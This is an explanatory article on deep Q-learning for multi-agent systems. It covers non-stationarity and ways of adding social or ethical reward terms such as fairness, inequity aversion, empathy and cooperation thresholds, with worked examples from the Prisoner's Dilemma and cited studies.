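# Deep Q-learning for multi-agent systems with social or ethical rewards

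## What is deep Q-learning, and what changes when several agents learn at once?

Deep Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to make better decisions by trial and error. A neural network estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring, and the program mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Researchers developed the method for a single learner, and its early successes came in Atari video games. But many problems involve several learners, such as traffic lights at neighbouring junctions or robots in one warehouse. A designer who wants each learner to take account of the others can add a part to its reward that depends on how the others fare, on fairness or on a rule of conduct.

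### Learning what an action is worth

The learner, or *agent*, observes the *state* of its environment and takes an *action*. It then receives a number, the *reward*, and the environment moves to a new state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nahavandi, 2018) illustrates this with a cart that has to balance a pole. The state is four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed). The two actions push the cart left or right, and every push that keeps the pole upright earns a reward of 1. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

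Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the agent needs a way to compare later rewards with present ones. It multiplies each reward by the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knew all the correct Q-values would not need to plan, since it could take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

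Q-learning estimates these values from experience. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $s'$. It then changes one estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The sum $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is called the *target*. It adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action in the next state, as currently estimated. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target.

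*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a three-cell corridor as an example. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The agent steps right from the middle cell and reaches the right-hand cell. The target is $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$, so the estimate for "right" in the middle cell rises from 0 to 0.5. In the next episode, the agent steps right from the left-hand cell into the middle. The reward is 0, so the target is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, and the estimate for "right" in the left-hand cell rises to 0.225. The value of the goal spreads backwards one cell at a time. The correct values are 0.976 for the middle cell and 0.857 for the left.

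Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the agent's estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 if several conditions hold. The rewards must be bounded. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often and keep a separate table entry for each pair of state and action. The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as in the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Finally, the average reward and the probability of each next state must depend only on the current state and action, through rules that don't change over time. A problem that meets this last condition is called a *Markov decision process*. The condition no longer holds when other agents are learning at the same time.

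### From a table to a network

A table is impractical for large problems. An Atari game has far more distinct screens than any table could hold, and an entry for one screen carries no information about a nearly identical one. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network called a deep Q-network, or DQN. Its input is the last four frames, and it has one output for each legal action, so a single pass yields all the Q-values for the current state. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the output for the action taken and the target. The 2013 network beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three.

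Earlier attempts to use neural networks with Q-learning often worked poorly because the estimates could diverge. Three additions to the basic method address stability and exploration.

The *replay buffer* is a store of past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames and trained on random batches of 32. Each transition can then serve in many updates, which saves data, and random sampling breaks up the strong resemblance between consecutive frames. The buffer also damps a feedback loop. If the best-looking action is to move left, new data come mostly from the left of the screen, and the network's next estimates rest on that lopsided sample; older experience evens it out. Q-learning can use old data like this because it is *off-policy*, meaning that it learns the value of the greedy choice whatever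 policy produced the data. (When partners are learning too, old data also record partners who have since changed.)

The *target network* is a second copy of the Q-network, used only to compute targets. Without it, each update to the Q-network would also shift the targets it is trained toward. The standard 2015 version of DQN copies the Q-network's current weights into the target network every fixed number of steps and keeps the target network unchanged in between.

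*Epsilon-greedy exploration* gives the agent the varied experience it needs to learn. The agent acts at random with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. Mnih and colleagues lowered $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames, so their agent began by acting entirely at random and never stopped exploring.

The maximum in the deep Q-learning target favours overrated actions, which pushes value estimates too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) introduced a common variant, Double DQN, to address this. Double DQN picks the next action with the current network and estimates that action's value with the target network. This removes part of the bias, but some remains, according to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025).

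Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, are the main alternative to deep Q-learning. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a popular one, and much research on social rewards uses it.

### Several agents in one environment

The standard model for several agents is the *Markov game*, also called a stochastic game. It has a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions and a reward function for each agent. All agents act at once, and the next state and each agent's reward depend on the actions of all of them. A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process.

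A single network could be trained to control every agent, but its number of outputs would grow exponentially with the number of agents, as Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Four agents with five actions each have 625 joint actions, while four separate networks need only five outputs each. This makes the *independent learner* appealing. It is an agent that learns from its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán describes running a single-agent algorithm for each agent as the most widely used shortcut in practice.

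Success is less clearly defined when several agents learn at once. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) notes that a Markov game has no single optimal policy, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. Game theorists therefore look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In Q-learning terms, each agent already takes the action with its highest Q-value given what the others are doing, so another round of improvement by any one agent changes nothing. A game may have several equilibria, and an equilibrium need not be good for any of the agents.

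The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual example of a bad one. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. In the table, the first number in each cell is the row agent's reward.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each agent therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. (Payoffs vary between papers; Garrido-Merchán gives the lone defector 5.) A *social dilemma* is any situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are better off if all cooperate.

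In a larger game, where agents move around a map and gather resources, cooperation and defection are whole policies rather than single actions, such as harvesting with restraint or stripping the field. To find out whether such a game is a social dilemma, researchers pair trained policies with one another, record the reward each receives, and check whether the resulting table has the same structure as the one above.

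### Why the convergence guarantee lapses

If only one agent is learning and its partners' policies never change, their behaviour is just another source of chance in the environment, with fixed probabilities. Garrido-Merchán proves that the learner then faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The theorem of Watkins and Dayan applies, and the resulting policy is a best response to those particular partners.

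When the partners also learn, the same action in the same state brings different rewards over time, because the partners respond differently. The fixed laws that the theorem relies on no longer hold, a problem called *non-stationarity*. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call the result a moving-target problem, because the best policy shifts whenever the others' policies do. An agent's prospects can change even when its own policy stays the same, a point that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes formally. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always cooperates earns 2.7 a round on average against a partner that cooperates nine times in ten, but if the partner learns to cooperate only one time in ten, the same behaviour earns 0.3.

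How much harm this does depends on the game. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner that cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $4p + (1-p) = 1 + 3p$. Both values change with $p$, but defecting is always worth exactly 1 more, so a learner tracking these changing values will still rank the two actions correctly.

In the stag hunt, an agent's best action depends on what its partner has learned. In the version that Garrido-Merchán uses, two hunters who go for the stag together get 4 each, a lone stag hunter gets 1, and a hare hunter always gets 3. If the partner goes for the stag with probability $q$, hunting stag is worth $1 + 3q$ on average, which exceeds 3 only when $q$ is above two thirds. The timing of learning also matters. DQN agents normally begin with $\epsilon$ at 1, so each first meets a partner that chooses at random.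 Against that partner, the stag is worth 2.5 and the hare 3, so the early data steer both agents towards hunting hare, which gives each of them less than hunting the stag together would.

In other games, the agents may never stop adapting to each other. Papoudakis and colleagues give the example of repeated rock-paper-scissors, where one agent comes to favour paper, the other learns to answer with scissors, the first adapts to that, and the cycle continues.

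A DQN lacks the 1992 convergence guarantee even when it learns alone, because the proof assumes a table and Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations. Independent learners can still succeed without the guarantee, but single-agent theory can't predict where they will end up. The theory that would replace it is still limited, and *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) describes the relationship between independent learning and equilibria in Markov games as "much less understood".

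### What a social term adds

The *task reward* is the reward an agent receives for its own objective. A *social term* is an additional part of the reward that depends on other agents' outcomes, on fairness or on a norm. The designer multiplies this term by a *social weight* and adds it to the task reward. The Q-learning update is the same, except that this total replaces $r$. The designer still has to determine where the information about other agents comes from, how large the weight should be, and which game the agents are now playing.

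An independent learner normally sees only its own reward, so a reward term that depends on a neighbour's welfare requires some measurement of that welfare. This is easy in a simulator, which already computes every agent's reward. Outside a simulator, somebody has to measure or report those rewards. An agent learning to share food also needs its network's input to show whether its neighbour is hungry. Otherwise, its Q-value for sharing can at best average over hungry and full neighbours, and the agent will share with both or with neither.

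The weight on the social term has no natural value, because points in a task and units of someone else's welfare have no common scale. Suppose the social term is the other agent's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a weight of 0.1, defecting against a cooperator brings a total of 4 and cooperating brings 3.3, so the dilemma remains. With a weight of 1, the totals are 4 and 6, so cooperating brings more. Ordinary engineering choices can also interfere with the weight. Mnih and colleagues turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward into −1 so that the same settings would work across games with very different scores. If a designer kept this step after adding a social term, totals of 4 and 6 would both become 1, and the network's training signal would no longer distinguish them.

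In the same example, a weight of 1 also makes cooperating the better reply to a defector, at 4 against 2, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium and mutual cooperation becomes the only one. Designers often add extra rewards just to speed up learning, a practice called *reward shaping*. One kind, potential-based shaping, rewards the agent for changes in a score assigned to each state, and under suitable conditions it provably leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. Garrido-Merchán stresses that shaping terms that depend on other agents' actions have no such guarantee, and that a scheme meant to encourage cooperation will generally turn the game into a different one.

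A social reward is usually meant to replace the original game with a modified one, so "stable" refers to the modified game. Two agents with a social weight of 1 will settle on cooperation and earn a task reward of 3 each, though either could still earn 4 by defecting. If one of them is paired with an agent that has no social term, the new agent defects and earns a task reward of 4. The first agent earns 0 but keeps cooperating, because its modified reward is still higher when it does.

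## How is a social or ethical aim written into the reward?

Researchers who want a learning agent to behave considerately most often change its reward, though they could also restrict its actions or alter its policy. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a review of work on ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning, lists 22 papers that modified the reward function and eight that modified the policy. The designer must express an idea such as fairness or kindness as a formula that yields one number per step, and formulas with similar aims can produce very different games.

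### Four moral rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The simplest social term is a share of what the others receive. If $r_i$ is agent $i$'s task reward and $w$ is the social weight, the agent learns from

$$R_i = r_i + w\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

With $w = 1$ the agent maximises the group's total, as a utilitarian would recommend. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, gave this reward and several others to DQN agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs shown earlier. Four of their rewards are meant to produce good behaviour. For a moral agent $M$ and an opponent $O$, they are:

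- **Sum of payoffs:** $r_M + r_O$.
- **Equality score:** $1 - \dfrac{|r_M - r_O|}{r_M + r_O}$.
- **Kindness bonus:** $\xi$ whenever the agent cooperates, and 0 otherwise.
- **Norm penalty:** $-\xi$ if the agent defects against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.

Tennant and colleagues set $\xi$ to 5, slightly above the highest payoff in the game, and found that smaller values did not change the overall results. Their moral agents learn from the moral reward alone, so the game payoff counts only as part of the sum. The table gives the agent's reward for a single round.

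| Reward | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game payoff | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of payoffs | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Equality score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kindness bonus | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Norm penalty (by opponent's *previous* move) | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Using the sum of payoffs as the reward is the same as setting the social weight to 1, as in the earlier case, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the opponent does. But the sum doesn't depend on how the payoffs are divided, so an agent receives a reward of 4 whether it exploits its opponent or is exploited.

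The equality score is 1 for both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The agent does best by matching its opponent's move, which it can't see in advance, and the reward doesn't favour mutual cooperation, even though that gives both players three times the game payoff of mutual defection. Adding the score to the game payoff instead of replacing the payoff would help a little. If the score has a weight of 2, mutual cooperation is worth 5, lone defection 4, mutual defection 3 and lone cooperation 0. That turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, so a player who expects its opponent to defect should still defect.

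The score also depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 1 to every payoff leaves the dilemma unchanged but raises the score for exploitation from 0 to 0.33. If both players receive 0, the fraction is undefined.

Because the kindness bonus does not depend on the opponent, an agent that learns from it should cooperate with everyone, including an opponent that always defects. The bonus also has a technical advantage, since other agents' learning cannot change the reward for an action. However, the differences between the Q-values a network has to learn can still be small. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Tennant and colleagues used, the correct Q-value is 500 for cooperating and 495 for defecting, because a single defection loses only one bonus in a long series.

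The norm penalty penalises defection against an opponent who has just cooperated. Against one who has just defected, both actions earn 0. Their correct Q-values are also 0, because an agent that cooperates from then on will never incur a penalty. Estimation error therefore determines which action the network rates higher. If the designer kept the game payoff and added the penalty to it, the payoff would break the tie in favour of defection for that round, while the penalty of 5 would still outweigh the gain of 1 from defecting against a previous cooperator. The result would resemble tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move.

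Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had introduced these four rewards with tabular Q-learning and different payoffs: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 4 for the defector and 1 for the cooperator. They also combined equality and kindness in equal parts, after rescaling the kindness bonus to the range from 0 to 1. With a rescaled bonus of 1, cooperating against a cooperator earns 1, while defecting earns 0.2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0.7 and defecting earns 0.5. Equality alone gives mutual cooperation and mutual defection the same score, and adding the kindness bonus makes mutual cooperation score higher.

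That result depends on the rescaling. With the original bonus of 5, kindness would have far outweighed equality. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, object to such composites because moral aims usually have no common scale, so the behaviour depends on how each is scaled, and a single number hides the trade-off. They also criticise rule-based methods because someone must write the rule in advance, and it fails in situations they did not foresee. For example, the norm penalty does not cover previous defectors.

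### Inequity aversion

The equality score treats being ahead and being behind alike. A model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 separates them. For $N$ agents, the utility of agent $i$ is

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i A_i - \beta_i B_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the average amount by which the others are ahead of the agent, and $B_i$ is the average amount by which they are behind it. Both averages are over all $N-1$ other agents, counting 0 for any agent that is not ahead (in $A_i$) or not behind (in $B_i$). The coefficient $\alpha_i$ sets how much the agent loses when others do better than it, a rough model of envy, and $\beta_i$ sets how much it loses when it does better than others, a rough model of guilt.

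In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the lone defector now gets $4 - 4\beta$ and the lone cooperator gets $-4\alpha$. Mutual cooperation still gives each agent 3, and mutual defection still gives each 1. Once $\beta$ exceeds one quarter, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. No value of either coefficient makes it the best reply to a defector, so guilt turns this game into a stag hunt too. Envy alone makes cooperating less attractive, because it adds to the loss from being exploited. It can help only if the agent can act against those who are ahead.

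Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the model to games that unfold over many steps. In such games, rewards arrive at different moments. An agent that eats an apple is ahead at that instant and behind a moment later when its neighbour eats one, even if they eat equally over the whole episode. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared smoothed rewards:

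$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

The envy and guilt terms use $e$, a decaying sum of rewards, instead of $r$, while the agent's own reward is unchanged. The product $\gamma\lambda$ controls how quickly past rewards fade. If it were 0.9, an apple would count as 1 when eaten, 0.9 one step later and so on, for a total of 10. This helps explain how small coefficients can matter. The strongest results came with $\alpha = 5$ for envy and $\beta = 0.05$ for guilt. A guilt coefficient of 0.05 would change nothing in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but when the lead from each apple persists, as in this example, it would reduce an agent's reward by up to 0.5 per apple.

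The agents in the experiment learned with A3C rather than deep Q-learning. A3C is an actor-critic method, which adjusts action probabilities directly using a learned value estimate. Groups of five agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In both games, an agent could fine another, which reduced the sender's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

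Agents without a social term failed to reach good outcomes in either game. In Cleanup, groups of five guilt-prone agents found solutions in which two of them consistently cleaned, but envy did not help. Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of cooperation the game requires. Clearing waste creates apples for the others and so reduces guilt directly, whereas a fine does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt brought a small improvement, while a single envious agent among five made the harvest sustainable by fining the agents that took too much, though the group lost much of what it gathered to fines.

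When Hughes and colleagues delayed the social term, its benefit disappeared. Overharvesting normally does its harm much later, but the undelayed term gives the learner a signal as soon as it overharvests. The main weakness was that other agents could exploit guilty ones, so guilt worked only when guilty agents made up a large share of the group. A designer can use the same formula in a DQN, but these results don't establish that DQN agents would learn the same policies.

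### Rewards based on accumulated well-being

Some social terms look at how well off the agents have become, instead of comparing their latest rewards. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, started from the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which gives priority to the worst-off. If $v_{\min}$ is the well-being of the worst-off agent, their term is

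$$F = \begin{cases}\xi & \text{if } v_{\min}\text{ rises}\\ 0 & \text{if it stays the same}\\ -\xi & \text{if it falls}\end{cases}$$

The designer adds a term $F$, which represents the social or ethical aim, to the task reward. Woodgate and colleagues tested this approach with DQN agents in a simulated berry harvest, where four agents could eat berries or throw them to one another. An agent's well-being was roughly the number of steps it could survive on its health and the berries it carried. The worst-off agents were better off with the added term than under ordinary DQN.

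The size of the term is fixed, so a tiny improvement for the worst-off earns the same reward as a large one. Every agent's health also falls at each step, so $v_{\min}$ usually falls whatever a given agent does, and penalizing every fall would often punish agents for something they couldn't prevent. In the experiments, the penalty of 0.4 applied only if an agent could have raised the minimum but chose a different action. Checking this requires knowing what the other actions would have done, which is far easier in a simulator than elsewhere.

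Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *DECAF*, a Double DQN system for allocating resources, used the change in the variance of accumulated wealth. If $z_i$ is agent $i$'s wealth and $\bar z$ the average, the agent's fairness reward is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[(z_i^{t}-\bar z_{t})^2 - (z_i^{t+1}-\bar z_{t+1})^2\Big]$$

Suppose two agents have 2 and 6 units, and 2 more become available. If the poorer agent gets them, each agent's distance from the average falls from 2 to 1, and each receives a fairness reward of 1.5. If the richer agent gets them, the distance grows to 3 and each receives −2.5. The agents' rewards add up to the fall in the group's variance. Because the reward is based on the change in inequality, it doesn't penalise agents at every step for inequality they inherited.

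Diminishing reward takes another approach, with no reference to other agents at all. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, multiplied each reward by a factor that depends on how much the agent has received recently:

$$R'_t = r_t \cdot F(I_t), \qquad I_t = \sum_{k=1}^{W} r_{t-k}$$

$I_t$ is the agent's total over the last $W$ steps. One version of $F$ shrinks exponentially as $I_t$ grows. A step version leaves the reward unchanged up to a threshold and reduces it to zero above that. An agent that has just eaten several apples then has little to gain from another, which leaves more for slower agents.

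Sun and colleagues tested this with independent DQN learners in a small apple-gathering game and a hunting game. Stronger agents could make two moves for each move of a weaker one. The weaker agents obtained noticeably more with the modified reward, and the step function worked over the widest range of settings. The effect largely vanished when apples were scarce, because an agent that seldom finds an apple never accumulates enough recent reward for the factor to take effect. Sun and colleagues regard this as desirable, because they wanted strong agents to hold back only when they had enough, but it gives weak agents the least protection when they most need it.

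### Empathic DQN

Apart from diminishing reward and the two rewards based only on actions, every formula so far requires a measure of how other agents are doing. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), the agent instead estimates how good another agent's situation is by computing what its own prospects would be in that agent's place.

The agent has two networks. The first, $Q$, is an ordinary Q-network for its own reward. The second, $Q_{emp}$, combines its own prospects with those it attributes to the other agent, and it is the one that chooses actions. A training step runs as follows:

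1. The agent takes the action with the highest $Q_{emp}$ value, apart from occasional random exploration. It observes its reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. The program builds a second version of the next state, $s'_{emp}$, in which the two agents have swapped places.
3. It trains $Q$ towards the usual target, $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$, where $\hat Q$ is the target network.
4. It looks up the value of the best action in the swapped state, $\max_{a'} \hat Q(s'_{emp},a')$. This stands in for the other agent's prospects.
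5. It trains $Q_{emp}$ towards a weighted average of the two:

$$y_{emp} = \beta\, y + (1-\beta)\,\gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s'_{emp}, a')$$

Here $\beta$ is the agent's *selfishness*, not the guilt coefficient above. When $\beta$ is 1, the method is ordinary deep Q-learning, and when it is 0, only the other agent's estimated prospects count. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. One move earns 1 and leads to a state worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the other agent. The agent's own target for this move is 8.2, and its empathic target is $4.1 + 0.9 = 5$. A second move also earns 1 but leads to a state worth 7 to the agent and 8 to the other. The agent's own target falls to 7.3, but its empathic target rises to 7.25, so it prefers the second move.

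The first experiment put a robot and a cat on a grid. When they collided, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. The robot earned 1 for every step it stayed operative, up to 500 steps, and the cat moved at random. Because the cat could end the robot's episode, the robot learned which positions were dangerous to itself. The swap then let it recognise when the cat was in one of them. Over five runs of each method, less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They also survived less well and learned more slowly, partly because a robot that harmed the cat removed the only danger on the grid.

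In the second experiment, a robot shared nine batteries with a simulated human who moved at random. The first battery was worth 1 to whoever took it, the second 0.9, and so on. Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller total divided by the sum of both totals. For two agents, this is the same as the equality score above. Equality was highest when selfishness was 0.5. A fully selfish robot hoarded batteries, and a robot with selfishness set to 0.25 ended up with fewer than the human.

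Both experiments suit the method unusually well because the two parties have similar interests. Neither should want a collision, and the batteries have the same value for both. The method's assumption that the other party values what the agent values fails when tastes differ. An empathic robot that earns reward for plugging itself into a wall socket would rate a cat's position near a socket as good for the cat. Bussmann and colleagues point out that two people can disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting, and that rewards specific to a task should carry over to other agents only narrowly. It is safer to assume that other agents also want to avoid physical damage. Bussmann and colleagues suggest letting the other party signal when something has gone badly for it, or learning its reward from its behaviour.

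The swap is also a demanding requirement, since the programmers wrote it by hand and it used the cat's position even when the cat was outside the robot's field of view. The other parties in both experiments followed a fixed random policy, so the results provide little evidence about how several empathic agents would learn together.

### What the network's input must contain

A reward based on other agents' outcomes requires measuring those outcomes, but not necessarily showing them to the agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simulator can compute the sum of payoffs without showing the payoffs to the agent, because the two moves fully determine the total. The norm penalty depends on the opponent's previous move, so the agent's state has to include that move. Tennant and colleagues included it in their DQN experiment, and their earlier tabular agents observed both players' previous moves.

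Leaving out such information makes the Q-value ill-defined. For example, a server hands out doughnuts one at a time to two customers, Ann and Ben. The reward is 1 for serving whoever has had fewer so far and −1 for serving whoever has had more. If the state records only who is at the counter, then when both are present, serving Ann sometimes gives a reward of 1 and sometimes −1, although the state and action are identical. As with the hungry and full neighbours earlier, the learner can only average over the two cases. That average depends on how often Ann was behind in the training data, which in turn depends on the server's own policy. Watkins and Dayan's proof requires the current state and action to fix the average reward, and here that condition fails even with a single learner.

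When the reward depends on history that the state leaves out, the remedy is to add that history to the state. Hughes and colleagues let each agent observe every player's smoothed reward. Woodgate and colleagues added everyone's well-being to the state. In DECAF, an agent can predict its own fairness reward from its wealth and the group's average, so a central controller needs to send it only one extra number. Sun and colleagues added the agent's own recent total, because without it the same apple would sometimes be worth 1 and sometimes 0 for no reason the agent could observe.

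Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, call fairness *non-Markovian* when it depends on the history of decisions and not just on the present state. In one of their examples, two countries share 80,000 vaccine doses. Country A could receive 20,000 a month for two months, followed by country B at the same rate, or each could receive 10,000 a month for four months. Each country gets 40,000 doses either way, but under the first plan B waits two months for its first dose. A designer therefore has to decide how to assess fairness and also when to assess it, which could be only at the end, at regular intervals, at every step, or after certain events, such as each millionth dose.

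Their solution pairs each state $s$ with a memory $m$, which a fixed rule updates after every action. For the doughnuts, $m$ could be the number each customer has received. The pair $(s,m)$ determines the reward, so ordinary Q-learning applies. Alamdari and colleagues proved that a finite memory is enough only if the measure of how well each party is doing takes finitely many values and a finite-state machine can track it. A count with no upper limit doesn't meet this condition, but a count in an episode of fixed length does, because the episode's length limits it.

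A larger state creates a new difficulty, which is that the agent has to learn what to do for every combination of state and memory. Alamdari and colleagues addressed this with an algorithm called FairQCM. Suppose the server gives Ann a doughnut when the counts are 3 and 2. What happens at the counter doesn't depend on those counts, and the reward rule is known. The program can therefore work out what the same action would have earned with counts of 4 and 2 or 3 and 4, and store those invented transitions in the replay buffer alongside the real one. Q-learning can use them because it is off-policy. For the tabular version, they proved convergence to the correct Q-values under the usual conditions, provided that the program picks the alternative memories before it sees the outcome. (If it invented extra transitions only after a lottery win, the agent would overestimate its chance of winning.)

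They tested versions of DQN in two simulations, with ten runs per method. In the first, a server had 100 steps to share doughnuts among five customers, each present 80% of the time. The reward was the sum of $\log(u_i + 1)$, where $u_i$ is the number of doughnuts customer $i$ has received, so giving a doughnut to a customer who had few raised the sum most. Wasting a doughnut on an absent customer earned 0. FairQCM, which trains on invented transitions, scored higher on fairness than DQNs that had the same kind of memory but no invented transitions. A recurrent network, which has to learn what to remember, did better than some of the hand-designed memories and learned to avoid waste faster.

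In the second simulation, a bank lent to two groups with different credit scores. The bank's reward decreased as the gap between the numbers of loans the groups had received widened, and the bank had to make a 10% profit. FairQCM again performed best, and all the methods met the profit target.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the invented transitions, because in the doughnut task FairQCM trained on batches of 2,048 transitions, while the DQNs with a hand-designed memory used batches of 64. Both tasks also had a single decision-maker serving several people. They show how to make a history-dependent reward learnable, but in a group of learning agents, the memory would not remove the non-stationarity caused by the other agents' changing policies.

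Long-running systems have another problem, since complete totals keep growing and the network keeps receiving values it was not trained on. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) proposed discounting past utilities, so that the memory stays within fixed bounds however long the system runs. If each step's utility is at most 1 and old utilities shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step, the running total can never exceed 10. Discounting also changes the kind of fairness the agent learns, because older losses count for less. At that rate, a loss from 50 steps ago counts for about half a percent of a loss today, so a customer who went hungry early on would soon have almost no claim to compensation.

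## How heavy should the social term be?

Every formula in the previous section contains a number that the designer has to choose, whether a social weight, a guilt coefficient or the size of a bonus. If the number is too small, the agents behave as if the social term were absent, and if it is too large, they may neglect the task. In a simple game, researchers can calculate the smallest weight that changes behaviour with basic algebra. In larger games, they have to train agents at several weights and see where behaviour changes.

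### The threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose each agent learns from its own payoff plus $w$ times the other agent's, with the same payoffs as before.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $3 + 3w$ | $4w$ |
| **Defect** | $4$ | $1 + w$ |
| **Advantage of cooperating** | $3w - 1$ | $3w - 1$ |

The advantage is the same in both columns, so cooperating is the better reply to any partner once $w$ exceeds 1/3. This follows from the two rules Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) use to build this version of the game. An agent gains 1 for itself by defecting, and it gives the other agent 3 by cooperating. An agent that weights the other's points by $w$ therefore compares a gain of 1 with a gain of $3w$.

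If the lone defector gets 5 instead of 4, the weight needed for cooperation depends on the other player's move. It must exceed 2/3 against a cooperator but only 1/4 against a defector. At a weight of 1/2, an agent does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. This is the game of Chicken, in which the stable outcomes have one player exploiting the other. A designer who raises the weight in small steps may therefore see new, unequal equilibria before cooperation becomes the best response to both moves.

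Willis and colleagues express the threshold as a share of reward. In what they call *reward exchange*, each of $n$ agents keeps a proportion $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

With two agents, dividing by $s$ gives $r_i + \frac{1-s}{s}\,r_j$. Dividing every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best, so keeping a share $s$ is equivalent to a social weight of $(1-s)/s$. That weight exceeds 1/3 exactly when $s$ is below 3/4. The *self-interest level* of a game is the largest share that agents can keep while cooperation remains the best choice whatever the others do. Here it is 3/4, where the two actions tie. A high level means a little concern for others resolves the dilemma. The level can never fall below $1/n$, because when $s = 1/n$ everyone receives an equal share of the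 group's total, which corresponds to a social weight of 1.

The share also depends on the size of the group. In a three-player version, where cooperation gives 1.5 to each of the two others, the self-interest level falls to 3/5. The equivalent social weight is still 1/3, but each agent keeps less because it has two others to share with. In another version, cooperation gives all 3 points to one neighbour. Each agent can then keep 3/4 if it sends the remaining quarter to the agent whose cooperation benefits it. A designer who knows which agents affect one another can therefore let each agent keep a good deal more of its own reward by sharing rewards only between those agents.

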